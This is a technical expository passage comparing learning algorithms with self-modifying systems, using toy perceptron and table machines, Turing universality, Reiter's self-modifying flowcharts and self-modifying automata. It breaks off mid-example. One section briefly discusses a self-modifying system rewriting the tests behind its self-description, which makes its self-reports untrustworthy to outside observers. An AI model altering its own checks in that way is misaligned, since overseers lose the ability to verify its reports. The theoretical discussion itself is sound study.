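# Measuring the power of a system's method of changing its own state: learning algorithms and self-modifying architectures compared

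## What a bound on a system's power to change itself must state

A computer system that learns or rewrites its own program has some method of changing what it has stored, and therefore what it will do next. A spam filter may adjust a few numerical weights whenever a user marks a message as junk, and an AI agent may edit its own source code. Learning theory and the theory of computation both provide formal limits, or bounds, on what these methods can achieve, such as the largest set of functions a method can reach or the smallest number of examples it needs.

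Systems that rewrite their own programs now exist. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) lists prompts, code, tools, retrieval memories and update rules among the things that current AI agents revise in themselves. Such an agent and a system that only adjusts its weights both alter their own memory, the agent by rewriting its program and the other system by following a training rule. Ranking the agent higher therefore requires stating in what sense its method is more powerful.

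### State, update rule and reachable set

A common notation helps. Write s for the state of a system: everything stored in it that can differ from one moment to the next, which takes in weights, tables, counters and any program text that the system can overwrite. Write e for the input that arrives at one step. For a learner, e is usually an example together with its right answer. The update rule U takes the present state and the latest input to the next state:

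s' = U(s, e)

A second function, the readout R, turns a state and a query q into an answer, R(s, q). Hold s still and let q run over all possible queries, and the readout gives a complete function from queries to answers. That function is the behaviour of the system in state s. (If answering a query also changes the state, one treats the query as a further input, and the behaviour becomes a map from sequences of queries to sequences of answers.)

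Now start the system in a state s₀ and feed it inputs e₁, e₂, and so on up to eₙ. The reachable set is the collection of all behaviours that some such sequence can produce:

Reach(s₀) = { R(s, ·) : s = U(… U(U(s₀, e₁), e₂) …, eₙ), for some n ≥ 0 and some inputs e₁, …, eₙ }

The definition covers every input sequence, including those no sensible teacher would send. It therefore limits the behaviours that any environment could produce in the system, but does not specify which behaviour a particular stream of data will produce.

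The notation applies equally to training and rewriting. If the state contains a program, U is the procedure that runs it. Wang and colleagues use the same form for self-modifying agents and split the state into five parts: the update rules, the family of functions the learner can represent, the architecture, the computing substrate, and a scheduler that selects and approves edits. Their reachable sets are narrower than the one above because the agent in their model can make an edit only if it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility.

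### The four things a bound names

A usable bound on a reachable set, or on the resources needed to move within it, must specify the machine model, which parts of the system are fixed and which can change, the resources allowed, and the standard of measurement.

The machine model is a precise account of what one step of computation can do. Turing (1936) introduced the standard one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* to capture what a person can calculate by following rules on paper. A Turing machine has a finite list of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. The present condition and the scanned symbol together pick out a line in a finite instruction table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move, and the next condition. For example, a machine with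 two conditions can print 010101… forever. In the first condition it writes 0, moves right and changes to the second, where it writes 1, moves right and changes back. Textbooks usually call these conditions "states", but the state s in the notation above also includes the contents of the tape and the position of the scanned square. Turing called this whole the complete configuration.

A Turing machine's instruction table never changes, but Turing showed that one fixed table can run any program. He wrote the instruction table of an arbitrary machine as a string of letters and put that string on the tape of another machine, now called the universal machine. The universal machine keeps this description in one stretch of tape and a record of the imitated machine's progress in another. In each round, it finds the latest configuration in the record, searches the description for the matching instruction,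 and writes out the next configuration. The rules on the tape can be, in Turing's phrase, "taken out and exchanged for others", so the universal machine can imitate a different machine without any change to its own table.

A Turing machine without its tape is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states and no other memory. An automaton with two states can track whether a string of any length contains an odd or even number of ones. No finite automaton can check whether an arbitrarily long string contains as many ones as zeros, because the difference between the two counts can exceed any fixed number of states. Every physical computer with n bits of memory is a finite automaton with at most 2ⁿ states, but the Turing machine is a more convenient model when memory is so plentiful that its limit doesn't affect the argument.

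A bound must also state which part of the system is fixed, meaning that the system's own operation can never alter it, and which part can change. In a learning algorithm, the update rule is fixed and only stored parameters or data change, whereas a self-modifying system can also change some of the instructions that govern updating. People can draw this line in different places for the same physical system, and *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features* (Goertzel, 2011) concludes that the distinction is fuzzy. A bound must still specify the line because it holds only for systems that leave the fixed part unchanged.

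A bound must state how much memory, how many computing steps and how many inputs the system may use. It must also state its yardstick, the quantity it limits. This could be which functions the system can compute, how long it takes, how much information it can take in, what it can learn at all, or how many examples it needs, which the VC dimension (a measure of a learner's capacity) helps to estimate. One system can do better than another on one yardstick and worse on a different one.

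### Three machines with four inputs

Three small machines illustrate the comparison. Each takes four binary inputs, x₁ to x₄, and outputs 0 or 1. There are 16 possible input patterns, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions. The machines are trained on examples, each of which pairs an input pattern x with a label y.

Machine A is a perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neural network. Its state consists of five weights, all zero at the start, and its readout gives the answer 1 if

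w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ > 0

and 0 otherwise. When A answers an example correctly, nothing changes. When it answers 0 and the label is 1, the update rule adds 1 to w₀ and to the weight of every input that is on; in the opposite case it subtracts 1 from the same weights. Let each weight be an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127 that stays put at the ends of its range.

Machine B stores a table instead of weights. The table has 16 one-bit entries, one for each input pattern, and all start at zero. Given an example (x, y), B overwrites the entry for x with y. The readout returns the entry for the current input. B never changes its update rule, so it is a learning algorithm, like A.

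Machine C starts out as A, with the same weights, update rule and readout, but it stores the update rule and readout in its changeable part, along with a counter of mistakes. At the thousandth mistake, the stored instructions copy C's current 16 answers into a table and then replace A's rule and readout with B's, so C runs as B from then on. Any other trigger would work for the count below, as long as some sequence of examples sets it off.

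### The first bound, by counting

Whatever its weights, A computes a linear threshold function, meaning one that compares a weighted sum with a cut-off. Many functions are not of this kind. Suppose A had to answer 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is on, with x₃ and x₄ both off. The weights would have to satisfy

w₀ ≤ 0, w₀ + w₁ > 0, w₀ + w₂ > 0, w₀ + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0, while adding the outer two gives 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so training cannot make A compute any function that contains this pattern.

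*Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives 1,882 as the number of remaining functions for four variables and cites the books and papers on threshold logic that enumerate them. This number is small enough to derive by hand. One can recode each input so that "off" is −1 instead of 0, which does not affect what a perceptron can represent, and treat w₀ as the weight of a fifth input that is always on. Seven patterns of weight sizes then cover all the functions, so the total is the number of ways to place the sizes and choose signs for the nonzero ones.

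| Sizes of the five weights | Placements × signs | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 × 2 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 10 × 8 | 80 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 20 × 16 | 320 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 × 32 | 32 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 10 × 32 | 320 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 × 32 | 160 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 30 × 32 | 960 |
| All patterns | | 1,882 |

So far 1,882 is only an upper bound on the number of functions A can reach. A's training rule might never reach some of them, even though suitable weights exist. The perceptron convergence theorem rules this out. Suppose some set of weights v puts the weighted sum of every example on the right side of zero by at least 1. Then the training rule makes at most r²‖v‖² mistakes, where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared weights and r² is the largest sum of squared inputs for any input pattern, including the constant input. For A, r² is 5. The patterns in the table, converted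 to inputs of 0 and 1, give a ‖v‖² of at most 153, so A makes at most 765 mistakes while learning any threshold function. By the same argument, every weight stays within 61 of zero, so 8 bits per weight are enough. A's reachable set is therefore exactly the 1,882 threshold functions.

B can reach all 65,536 functions, because sixteen examples, one for each input pattern, can set its table to any values. C can also reach all of them. A thousand examples with labels that contradict its answers trigger the replacement, and sixteen more fill in the table.

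The base-2 logarithm of the size of a reachable set gives the number of yes-or-no choices that training can settle. This is about 10.9 bits for A and 16 for B and C. C's ability to rewrite itself gives it 5.1 bits more than A but no more than B, which rewrites no instructions. The gain over A comes from the table, because if C had replaced only its training rule and kept the weighted sum as its readout, it could have reached no more than the 1,882 functions it began with. Wang and colleagues distinguish the same two kinds of edit in a learner that fits polynomials. A new optimiser changes how the learner moves through a fixed family of functions, while a higher degree changes the family.

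The gap also depends heavily on the number of inputs. With two inputs, a perceptron can represent 14 of the 16 functions, and with three, 104 of 256. The share falls to 2.9 per cent with four inputs and about 0.002 per cent with five (94,572 of some 4.3 billion). With nine inputs, the largest case OEIS lists, specifying one of the perceptron's functions takes 57 bits, compared with 512 for a table.

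### Counting states, and leaving out the resources

States are easier to count than behaviours, and people often count them instead. A's five 8-bit weights allow 2⁴⁰ states, more than a trillion, while B has 65,536. A therefore has about 17 million times as many states as B but reaches only about one thirty-fifth as many functions. On average, nearly 600 million settings of A's weights produce the same behaviour. Programs have the same redundancy. When Turing numbered his machines, he noted that adding irrelevant lines to an instruction table produces a new description number for a machine that prints the same sequence. The number of states is still an upper bound on the number of behaviours, though it may be a very loose one, and it gives no lower bound.

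The other common mistake is to call a method powerful without stating how much time and memory it may use. Turing's definition of a computable function sets no limit on tape or time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that a function should not count as uncomputable merely because a machine ran out of either. As a result, some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Comparisons between methods are also less informative without limits. With unlimited time and memory, a universal machine whose table never changes can run any self-modifying program step by step, so the two methods can compute the same functions.

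When resources are limited, the systems differ again, sometimes in a different order. If training may use only one example, A can reach two functions (always 0 and always 1) and B can reach 17. With four examples, B can reach 2,517. With 999, B can reach every function, but C is still confined to A's 1,882 because it has not yet made the thousand mistakes that trigger its replacement. C therefore matches B when examples are unlimited, but only matches A when there are 999. A memory limit can put B at a disadvantage. For 30 inputs, a perceptron needs 31 weights, which take up fewer than 2,000 bits even at 64 bits each, while B's table needs more than a billion bits. A device with a million bits of memory can therefore run the perceptron but not B.

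## Deciding what counts as program and what counts as data

Machine C counts as a self-modifying system because its training rule is stored in memory that C can overwrite. An engineer could build another machine that gives the same answers as C after every sequence of examples but never changes its rule. The machines' behaviour therefore does not determine which stored items are program and which are data, so anyone who compares learning algorithms with self-modifying systems must first specify this.

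### Giving a self-modifying system a fixed rule

Turing's universal machine handles program and data in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it copies, marks, compares and erases both the imitated machine's rules and the record of that machine's progress as strings of letters. Before Turing, people thought of machine, program and data as three separate things, but Davis (2013), in *Universality is Ubiquitous*, calls their distinctness "an illusion".

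Ordinary processors also mix program and data. Touili and Ye (2019), in *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code*, give a short program in which the byte ff tells the processor to push a number onto its stack. Another instruction then overwrites that byte with 0c, the code for a jump, so the processor will jump if it returns to the same address. The same byte is therefore data when an instruction writes it and program when the processor executes it. Godfroy (2014), in *Abstract Self Modifying Machines*, likewise defines program as what a machine can execute and data as what it can read and write, and notes that nothing distinguishes them at the lowest level.

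This makes it possible to describe any self-modifying program as a system with a fixed update rule. Write p for the program text that the system can overwrite and d for everything else it stores, and treat the pair as a single state, s = (p, d). Then define an interpreter I, which reads p, carries out its instructions on the latest input e, and returns whatever p and d have become:

(p', d') = I(p, d, e)

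Since p and d together make up s, this is the same as s' = I(s, e), which has the form of the update rule s' = U(s, e). The text p may change at every step, but the interpreter I does not, because it only carries out the instructions in p. In machine C, p contains A's training rule and readout, along with an instruction to replace them at the thousandth mistake, which the interpreter carries out like any other instruction.

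C is simple enough that one can also remove the program text altogether. Take a machine that stores five 8-bit weights, a 16-bit table, a 10-bit mistake counter and a one-bit flag, 67 bits in all. Its permanent rule has two branches:

- While the flag is 0, the machine answers and trains as A does and counts its mistakes. At the thousandth, it copies its 16 current answers into the table and sets the flag to 1.
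- While the flag is 1, it answers from the table and overwrites entries as B does.

This flag version gives the same answers as C for every sequence of examples. It can reach the same 65,536 functions, and the same 1,882 with 999 examples. Yet the flag version is a learning algorithm, because its update rule never changes, while C is a self-modifying system.

Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a learner that switches optimisers when some condition holds. They still class it as an online learning algorithm, because a single function maps its history to its next update. *Dynamic Level Sets* (2026) instead calls a system self-modifiable if it can add, replace or delete its own rules, and says such a system is generally non-autonomous, meaning that the rules governing it change over time. Both descriptions fit C. If the state includes only the weights, C's rule changes, but if the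 state also includes the rule, the function that updates the state stays the same.

### What the conversion costs

Touili and Ye prove that a conversion like the one with the flag works for a class of programs, which they model as pushdown systems. A pushdown system has a finite set of control points (places in the program) and a stack. Each rule applies at a given control point when a given symbol is on top of the stack, and determines where to move and what replaces the symbol. In the self-modifying version, some rules instead replace one rule in the current set with another. An ordinary pushdown system can imitate this if each of its control points records both the place in the program and the current set of rules.

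Touili and Ye's worked example has four control points and four rules, one of which swaps one rule for another. Four rules have 2⁴ = 16 possible subsets, so the full conversion produces 4 × 16 = 64 control points. Each additional rule doubles that number, and with 30 rules the conversion multiplies the original number of control points by more than a billion. They therefore developed algorithms that analyse the self-modifying system directly, and found in tests that this was much more efficient than converting the system first.

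C needs only one extra bit because its designer chose the single replacement rule in advance. A system that could write itself any 1,000-bit program would need a fixed rule with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches. An interpreter avoids this by leaving the program as text, but it needs extra steps to read it. *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs*, which takes its examples from malware that hides its real code, also gives a method for rewriting self-modifying programs as programs that don't modify themselves.

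One can also redescribe an ordinary learner as self-modifying. A's five weights can be read as a small program that determines when to answer 1. A runs this program on each example to decide whether to change the program, so under this reading the changeable part contains some of the instructions that govern updating, and A is a self-modifying system. B can't be redescribed this way because it overwrites entries in its table without consulting the table. Even if the table is read as sixteen instructions, they never govern updating. The question arises in practice with neural networks. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) describes networks that can change all their own variables, which blurs the usual distinction between weights and activations, the temporary values a network computes as it runs.

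### Goertzel's measure of self-programming

Letting each architecture draw its own line between program and data makes systems difficult to compare. Goertzel imagines two systems that run the same ten cognitive processes. The first has the processes as permanent parts of its architecture, while the second has only a simple operating system for software agents, onto which someone has loaded the processes. If both systems improve the same process in the same way, the change is self-programming in the first, because it alters the infrastructure, but ordinary learning in the second, because it alters only content.

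Goertzel met the same problem in OpenCog, the AI architecture he was working on. OpenCog's inference process could exist as C++ code or as a small program in OpenCog's own language, Combo. If OpenCog learned to edit and recompile its C++ code, it could improve its inference by either route, and Goertzel sees no fundamental difference between them. He therefore proposes a measure that doesn't depend on where an architecture keeps its code. For a feature x of the system and a period of time T:

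self-programming(x, T) = amount learned about x during T × how critical x is to intelligence during T

To find the amount learned, one compares the system's intelligence in possible histories where feature x changed as it actually did with its average intelligence over all histories. A feature is critical to the extent that its changes help predict changes in the system's intelligence. Goertzel makes this precise with "feature quality", roughly how much information the value of x gives about the output of programs that are good at the task, averaged over those programs.

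Computing the measure therefore takes four things:

- a number for the intelligence of the system and its close variants, which in turn requires a probability distribution over pairs of environments and goals;
- a division of the system's state into features;
- a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and in one version over possible systems too;
- a value for each feature's quality, including a setting for how good a program must be to count.

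The distribution over goals can by itself determine how critical a component is. A crude measure of intelligence is the share of target functions that a machine can learn perfectly. If all 65,536 functions are equally likely, replacing A's weighted sum with B's table raises the score from 2.9 to 100 per cent, so the readout is highly critical. If every target is a threshold function, the score is 100 per cent with either readout.

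Goertzel writes that there are many ways to formalise the idea and that he doesn't yet know which is best. He also remains "ambivalent" about whether self-programming is an important notion for artificial general intelligence at all. Neither version of his measure gives a bound on what a system could come to do. The first grades something the system has learned, and the second, which extends the measure to whole systems, averages that grade over randomly chosen acts of learning.

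### Levels of self-programming

Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, grade systems by how deep their changes go. They start from a virtual machine, a level of description at which the system has a fixed, finite set of basic actions. A program is a structure of such actions, and data are the parts that the machine can't execute. The same text can be a program on one virtual machine and data on another. They then distinguish three levels:

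1. The system composes new programs from its given actions.
2. It also creates new basic actions.
3. It also changes the principles by which it does these things, which may mean replacing programs that its designers supplied.

Something must control the changes at every level, so the regress has to stop somewhere. Adjusting parameters does not count, because it doesn't compose a program out of actions, so A is excluded. C is harder to place because it replaces a program its designer supplied, which suggests level three, but the designer also wrote the replacement. Thórisson and colleagues require experience to determine the details of a new program, and in C experience determines only when the switch occurs and which answers go into the table.

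Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, instead separates changes to local rules, changes to the rules or mechanisms that control learning, and changes to the criterion by which a system evaluates its own changes. A weight update counts as a local self-modification as long as the optimiser belongs to the system, so A again counts as self-modifying.

A system that can change itself more deeply is not necessarily more powerful. If the basic actions are enough to build a universal machine, a level-one system can already write an interpreter for anything a level-three system might become. Deeper changes may save time, but they don't let the system compute any new functions.

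A similar ranking of logic programs, which store facts and rules and draw conclusions from them, shows how much depends on the part that stays fixed. One might expect a program that can only rewrite its facts to be weaker than one that can also add rules, and expect deleting rules and rewriting the logic itself to add further power. Suppose the program's only rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Rewriting facts can change who is whose grandparent, but the program must add rules to answer questions about ancestors in general.

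The fact-rewriting program can be given one more permanent rule, which accepts a statement whenever a stored fact lists it as the conclusion of a rule whose conditions all hold. The program can then store the ancestor rule as a fact and later remove it, so rewriting facts has the same effect as adding and deleting rules. With a few more permanent rules, it can store its method of inference as facts too. A program that only rewrites facts can therefore compute the same functions as one that also changes its rules or its method of inference, though the two may still differ in other ways.

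A formal result in *On Self-Modifying Programs* (1972) also supports this view. The paper studies Ianov schemata, which are flowcharts that leave the meaning of each operation unspecified. Every self-modifying schema in its model has an equivalent ordinary schema, but some programs that grow as they run do not. In this model, letting a program grow therefore adds more expressive power than letting it rewrite itself.

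*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) argues that making a fixed part modifiable can only raise the upper limit on an agent's performance, since one could always set that part to its old value. It adds that the dynamics of learning might get in the way, and they easily can. For example, a variant of C that responds to its first mistake by replacing its training rule and readout with the instruction "always answer 0" can reach only one function, while A, which can't change its own rule, reaches 1,882. The argument applies to the best system one could build with the extra freedom, but what a given system can reach depends on the edits it actually makes. Thórisson and colleagues similarly warn that, without good principles to guide it, a self-programming system is worse off than a conventional one because more can go wrong.

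### Whether the result depends on the interpreter

These measures all assume some interpreter. Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects that this makes claims about software alone subjective. He writes the outcome as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the interpreter and f₃ is the environment. The same f₁ can do something quite different under another f₂. Bennett calls the habit of treating software as a mind separate from its hardware "computational dualism", after Descartes's division of mind from body.

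Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that favours the shortest programs that could have produced its observations. The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. Switching machines changes the agent's number of errors by at most a constant if it only predicts a sequence, but the choice can matter much more if the agent also acts. Bennett cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, who found that AIXI is the most intelligent agent under a standard definition of machine intelligence if it uses the same universal machine as the definition.

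The objection applies to Goertzel's measure, which needs a number for intelligence, and also to simpler measures, such as the amount of code a system rewrites. At the thousandth mistake, C overwrites the text of its training rule and readout, while the flag version changes one bit of its flag. Measuring the amount of rewritten code would give the two machines different scores even though they behave identically.

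One can address this problem by fixing the interpreter and reporting it. Thórisson and colleagues do this when they define actions and programs only with respect to a chosen virtual machine. Program lengths and running times then have definite values, and one can compare systems that run on the same interpreter. Applying the results to another interpreter takes more care, because a translator between two universal machines adds a fixed length to every program. This added length hardly matters for a program of a billion bits, but it could easily exceed the 16 bits of B's table.

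Bennett prefers to drop the distinction between software and hardware and describe a system by its inputs and outputs, using a vocabulary of statements about the environment. In his account, the best learner chooses the policy that fits the examples while ruling out as little else as possible. This avoids choosing an interpreter, but the result depends on the vocabulary, and his proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely because nothing in the environment favors one goal over another. His upper bound on intelligence allows for the best possible vocabulary, which he accepts no finite system can reach. Anyone using his method should therefore also state the vocabulary and the assumption about tasks they have fixed.

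### Systems that change their own tests

Fixing the interpreter does not guarantee that a system can keep track of its own changes, because the system might alter the tests it uses to examine itself. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, studies this case with operator algebra. Each possible state of the system becomes one axis of a vector space, and the system's activities become linear operators, which turn one vector into another. Let U be the update, D the tests by which the system tells its own features apart, and M the process that produces its description of itself. (Perrier writes R for M.) The commutator

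[U, D] = UD − DU

compares testing first and then updating with doing them in the opposite order. It is zero when the order makes no difference.

C can serve as an example if we add a spare bit where D records which training rule is in force. Suppose C has made 999 mistakes and is about to make another. If D comes first, it records A's rule, and the update then installs B's. If the update comes first, D records B's rule. The bit's final value depends on the order, so the commutator is not zero.

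Perrier proves that such a mismatch generally spreads to the system's self-description. Suppose M combines D, through sums and products, with operators that commute with U. Commutators follow a product rule, [U, XY] = [U, X]Y + X[U, Y]. Applying it repeatedly removes every part that commutes with U and leaves

[U, M] = Σⱼ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ

where the Aⱼ and Bⱼ depend on how M combines its parts. Unless these terms happen to cancel or vanish, updating a self-description gives a different result from describing the updated system.

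Perrier uses "supplement" for whatever commutes with the update U. The update leaves this part unchanged, which makes it possible to identify the system as the same one afterwards. He counts Bennett's interpreter as an external supplement. He argues that a maximally adaptive system could not keep any part of itself permanently fixed, including its tests, and so would have no guaranteed supplement. The reduction to a fixed rule limits how far this can go in practice, since a program on a computer always needs something beneath it to execute it. Koch adds that any definite evaluation needs a criterion that stays fixed during the evaluation, and finds no uncontroversial case of a current AI system revising its own criterion.

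The formalism adds a reason to be wary of self-reports. If a system can rewrite the tests behind its description of itself, an outside observer needs a test that the system can't write to. But the formalism gives no number for the system's power, and a nonzero commutator does not prove that a system has changed its tests. For example, if A has a spare cell in which D records the weight w₀, the order of recording and updating matters whenever an example changes w₀, even though A has changed only a weight.

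### Drawing the line in practice

Separating a system's program from its data starts with choosing the system's outer boundary. Koch points out that an ordinary language model generally doesn't change its weights while it answers, but a training pipeline does. If the boundary includes the pipeline, the larger system may be modifying itself; otherwise, someone else is modifying the model. Moving the boundary produces a different system, so a bound on the model alone doesn't apply to the model together with its pipeline.

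The next step is to list the components inside the boundary, mark each as fixed or changeable, and name whatever can write to it. For C and its flag version, the list looks like this:

| Component | C | Flag version | What can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Changeable | Changeable | A's training rule |
| Mistake counter | Changeable | Changeable | The counting step |
| Table | Changeable | Changeable | The replacement step, then B's training rule |
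| Training rule and readout | Changeable | Fixed | The replacement step in C, nothing in the flag version |
| Flag | None | Changeable | The replacement step |
| Interpreter or hardware | Fixed | Fixed | Nothing |

The last step is to describe the same system in another way and check which claims still hold. "C rewrites its training rule" no longer holds, because the flag version behaves the same way with a rule that never changes. "C can reach all 65,536 functions" and "C can reach at most 1,882 before its thousandth mistake" both still hold.

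The claim that C changes the way it learns also holds for the flag version. Koch proposes a transfer test for such claims: a change to the learning procedure should show up across several tasks, while a change to a local rule should leave the manner of learning mostly unchanged. Starting from zero weights, a single example with the label 1 makes A's rule answer 1 to all 16 input patterns. Starting from a table of zeros, the same example makes B's rule answer 1 to only one pattern. Both C and the flag version therefore generalise differently before and after the replacement. Claims about running time carry over less reliably between the two versions, because C has to read its rule from memory and the flag version has it built in. A bound on time must therefore name the interpreter.

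## Bounding which functions the system can compute

Machine C and its flag version divide program from data differently but compute the same functions. The set of functions a system can compute is therefore a useful measure for comparing architectures. By this measure, self-modification adds nothing to a system that can already run any program. A weaker system can gain from it, and how much depends mainly on whether the changes let the system grow without limit.

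### The simulation argument

A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right output for every input on which the function is defined. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines a universal machine U by the equation

U(⟨i, x⟩) = Tᵢ(x)

where Tᵢ is the Turing machine with description i, and ⟨i, x⟩ is that description together with the input x. The description stays the same throughout the run, so the equation doesn't cover self-modifying programs directly, but it does cover the fixed interpreter that runs them. Let i describe the interpreter, and let x contain the self-modifying program p along with p's own input. U always reads the next instruction from the text of p as it stands at that moment, so the simulation stays correct however often p rewrites itself. If p never halts, U runs forever too. An ordinary Turing machine can therefore compute every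 function that a self-modifying program can compute. The converse also holds, since a self-modifying program may leave its own text alone. Raymond Reiter, the computer scientist who wrote *On Self-Modifying Programs*, treated the result as obvious in 1972: "no form of self-modification can enlarge the class of computable functions".

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) extends the argument to agents that generate candidate problem-solvers, evaluate them, revise their own improvement procedure, and choose a solver to run. A single machine can simulate the whole process step by step, however many revisions the agent makes. The theorem also covers agents that consult an oracle, a black box that instantly answers one kind of question, possibly one that no program can answer. The simulating machine then needs only the same oracle. Computable revisions therefore never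 let an agent solve a problem that no fixed program with the same oracle can solve. One such problem is deciding which programs that use the oracle eventually halt.

The theorem covers any solver that the agent produces after a finite number of stages, but not answers that only have to become right eventually, which is an easier standard. Within the theorem's limits, two agents with the same oracle can still perform very differently, and an agent may keep finding useful revisions forever.

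### Where the argument stops

The simulation argument allows the simulation to take far more time or memory than the original program. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (Morse and Kozsik, 2026) points out that the argument also leaves out outside inputs such as clock readings. The paper's protected program computes a checksum of its own code, rewrites itself as it does so, and checks how long the work took. An attacker can defeat this check by replaying clock readings from a genuine run, because a simulator that receives the same readings will produce the same output. If the clock is accurate, however, the simulator's different running time changes the readings, so the program can detect the simulator.

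The argument also requires a universal machine with unlimited tape, so it can't distinguish between small systems, which need a separate analysis. Every function of four binary inputs is computable, so by this argument machines A, B and C are equally powerful, even though A can reach far fewer of these functions than B and C. Wang and colleagues note a similar limit for agents that change the machine they run on. Moving from one universal machine to another preserves what the agent can solve, apart from simulation overhead, but moving to a machine with finite memory can make some things impossible to learn.

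### Programs that replace their own instructions

Reiter carried out such an analysis for Ianov schemata, the flowcharts that leave the meaning of each operation unspecified. The control of an ordinary schema can keep track of only one thing, its current position in the flowchart. Reiter added instructions that replace the operation in another line, and "go to" instructions whose destination can change. The number of lines stays the same. A very small program of this kind might look like this:

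- L1: do X, then go to L2.
- L2: replace the operation in L1 with Y, then go to L3.
- L3: if p is true, go to L1; otherwise go to L4.
- L4: halt.

The program does X the first time round and Y every time after that. Reiter's proof converts any such program into an ordinary flowchart by splitting its nodes, which means making a separate copy of a line for each version of the program that can reach it. A version is defined by the current contents of the replaceable lines and the current destinations of the changeable jumps. In the example, only the operation in L1 changes, so there are two versions, one where L1 holds X and one where L1 holds Y.

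The conversion follows the program from the start. It first copies L1 and L2 for the case where L1 holds X. L2 then changes the operation in L1 to Y, so the conversion copies L3 and L4 for the case where L1 holds Y. If p is true, the program returns to L1, but the existing copies of L1 and L2 are for X, so the conversion makes new ones for Y. The new copy of L2 leads to L3 with Y in L1, which has already been copied, so the conversion links back to that copy and stops copying. Finally, it writes X into the first copy of L1 and Y into the second, and deletes both copies of L2, which are no longer needed. The resulting flowchart does X and tests p. While p is true, it does Y and tests p again, and when p is false, it halts.

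The procedure always ends, because a fixed number of lines with a fixed list of possible contents allows only finitely many circumstances. The resulting program can still be large. If the original has ten replaceable lines, each of which can hold any of three operations, the result may need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies of every line. Reiter counts the two programs as equivalent only if they can go through the same sequences of operations and test results, whatever the operations mean.

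The result also holds for many extensions of the model. A program may replace its tests, copy one line over another, erase lines, or create new lines that its text already specifies, and an ordinary flowchart can still match it. Reiter explains that the flowchart can imitate all these changes by setting and testing a finite number of switches. The flag in the flag version of C is one such switch. Algorithms can decide whether an Ianov schema halts and whether two Ianov schemata are equivalent, and the equivalence between self-modifying and ordinary schemata makes the same questions decidable for self-modifying ones.

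Touili and Ye's conversion of self-modifying pushdown systems works for the same reason. The stack can grow without limit, but the system can use only finitely many sets of rules.

### A program that grows

Reiter then added an instruction that creates a new line each time the program executes it. His example has six lines to begin with. (The operation A has nothing to do with machine A, and H is the instruction to halt.)

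- L0: if q is true, go to L3; otherwise go to L1.
- L1: do A, then go to L2.
- L2: do H.
- L3: create a new line, then go to L4.
- L4: copy L1 into the new line, then go to L5.
- L5: make L1 lead to the new line, then go to L0.

If q is false at the first test, the program does A once and halts. If q is true, L4 copies "do A, then go to L2" into the new line, and L5 makes L1 lead there. The program now contains a chain of two A's. Each further true result adds another A to the chain, and the first false result sends the program down it. If q is true twice and then false, for example, the program does A three times. In general, its complete runs have the form

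qⁿ⁻¹, not-q, Aⁿ, H

where n can be any whole number from 1 upwards. No Ianov schema has exactly these runs, because after the last test the flowchart would have to keep track of how many times q had been true, and a flowchart with a fixed number of lines has only that many positions with which to do so.

The instruction that creates lines causes the whole difference. Reiter notes that a program with the instructions in L4 and L5, which copy a line and redirect a jump, still has an equivalent ordinary schema if it can't create new lines.

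### Finite automata that add states

Rubinstein and Shutt (1993), in *Self-Modifying Finite Automata*, study the same kind of growth in an even simpler device. An ordinary finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, and each transition takes it from one state (in the textbook sense of an internal condition) to another when it reads a particular letter. Some automata also have empty moves, which read no letter, or offer a choice of transitions. An automaton accepts a string if some sequence of transitions reads the whole string and ends in an accepting state. The strings it accepts form its language, and a language is regular if an ordinary finite automaton accepts it. Accepting or rejecting a string computes a yes-or-no function of it, so limits on the languages an automaton can accept are also limits on the functions it can compute.

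In a self-modifying finite automaton, a transition can also add new transitions, which may lead to or from new states. The designer can't name these states in advance, so the automaton refers to them through registers. Each register holds the latest state created through it. An added transition can start or end at one of the original states, at "old" (the state now in the register), or at "new" (a newly created state, which replaces the old one in the register). Once a state has left its register, the automaton can still pass through it but can't attach more transitions to it.

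A transition's order limits which transitions it can add. A zeroth-order transition adds nothing, a first-order transition can add only zeroth-order ones, and a second-order transition can add first-order ones. So only the original transitions in a first-order automaton can change it.

### An example: n a's followed by n b's

Consider the language that contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, along with the empty string. Rubinstein and Shutt's automaton for it needs one register and four original states, here called Start, Read, Turn and End. End is the accepting state. There are three original transitions:

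| Transition | Letter it reads | Transition it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Read | None | From new to End, reading nothing |
| Read to Read | a | From new to old, reading b |
| Read to Turn | None | From Turn to old, reading nothing |

On the string aabb, which Keung and Tyagi, in *State Space Reconfigurability*, also use to trace the machine, the automaton runs as follows:

1. It moves from Start to Read and creates a state N₀, with an empty move from N₀ to End.
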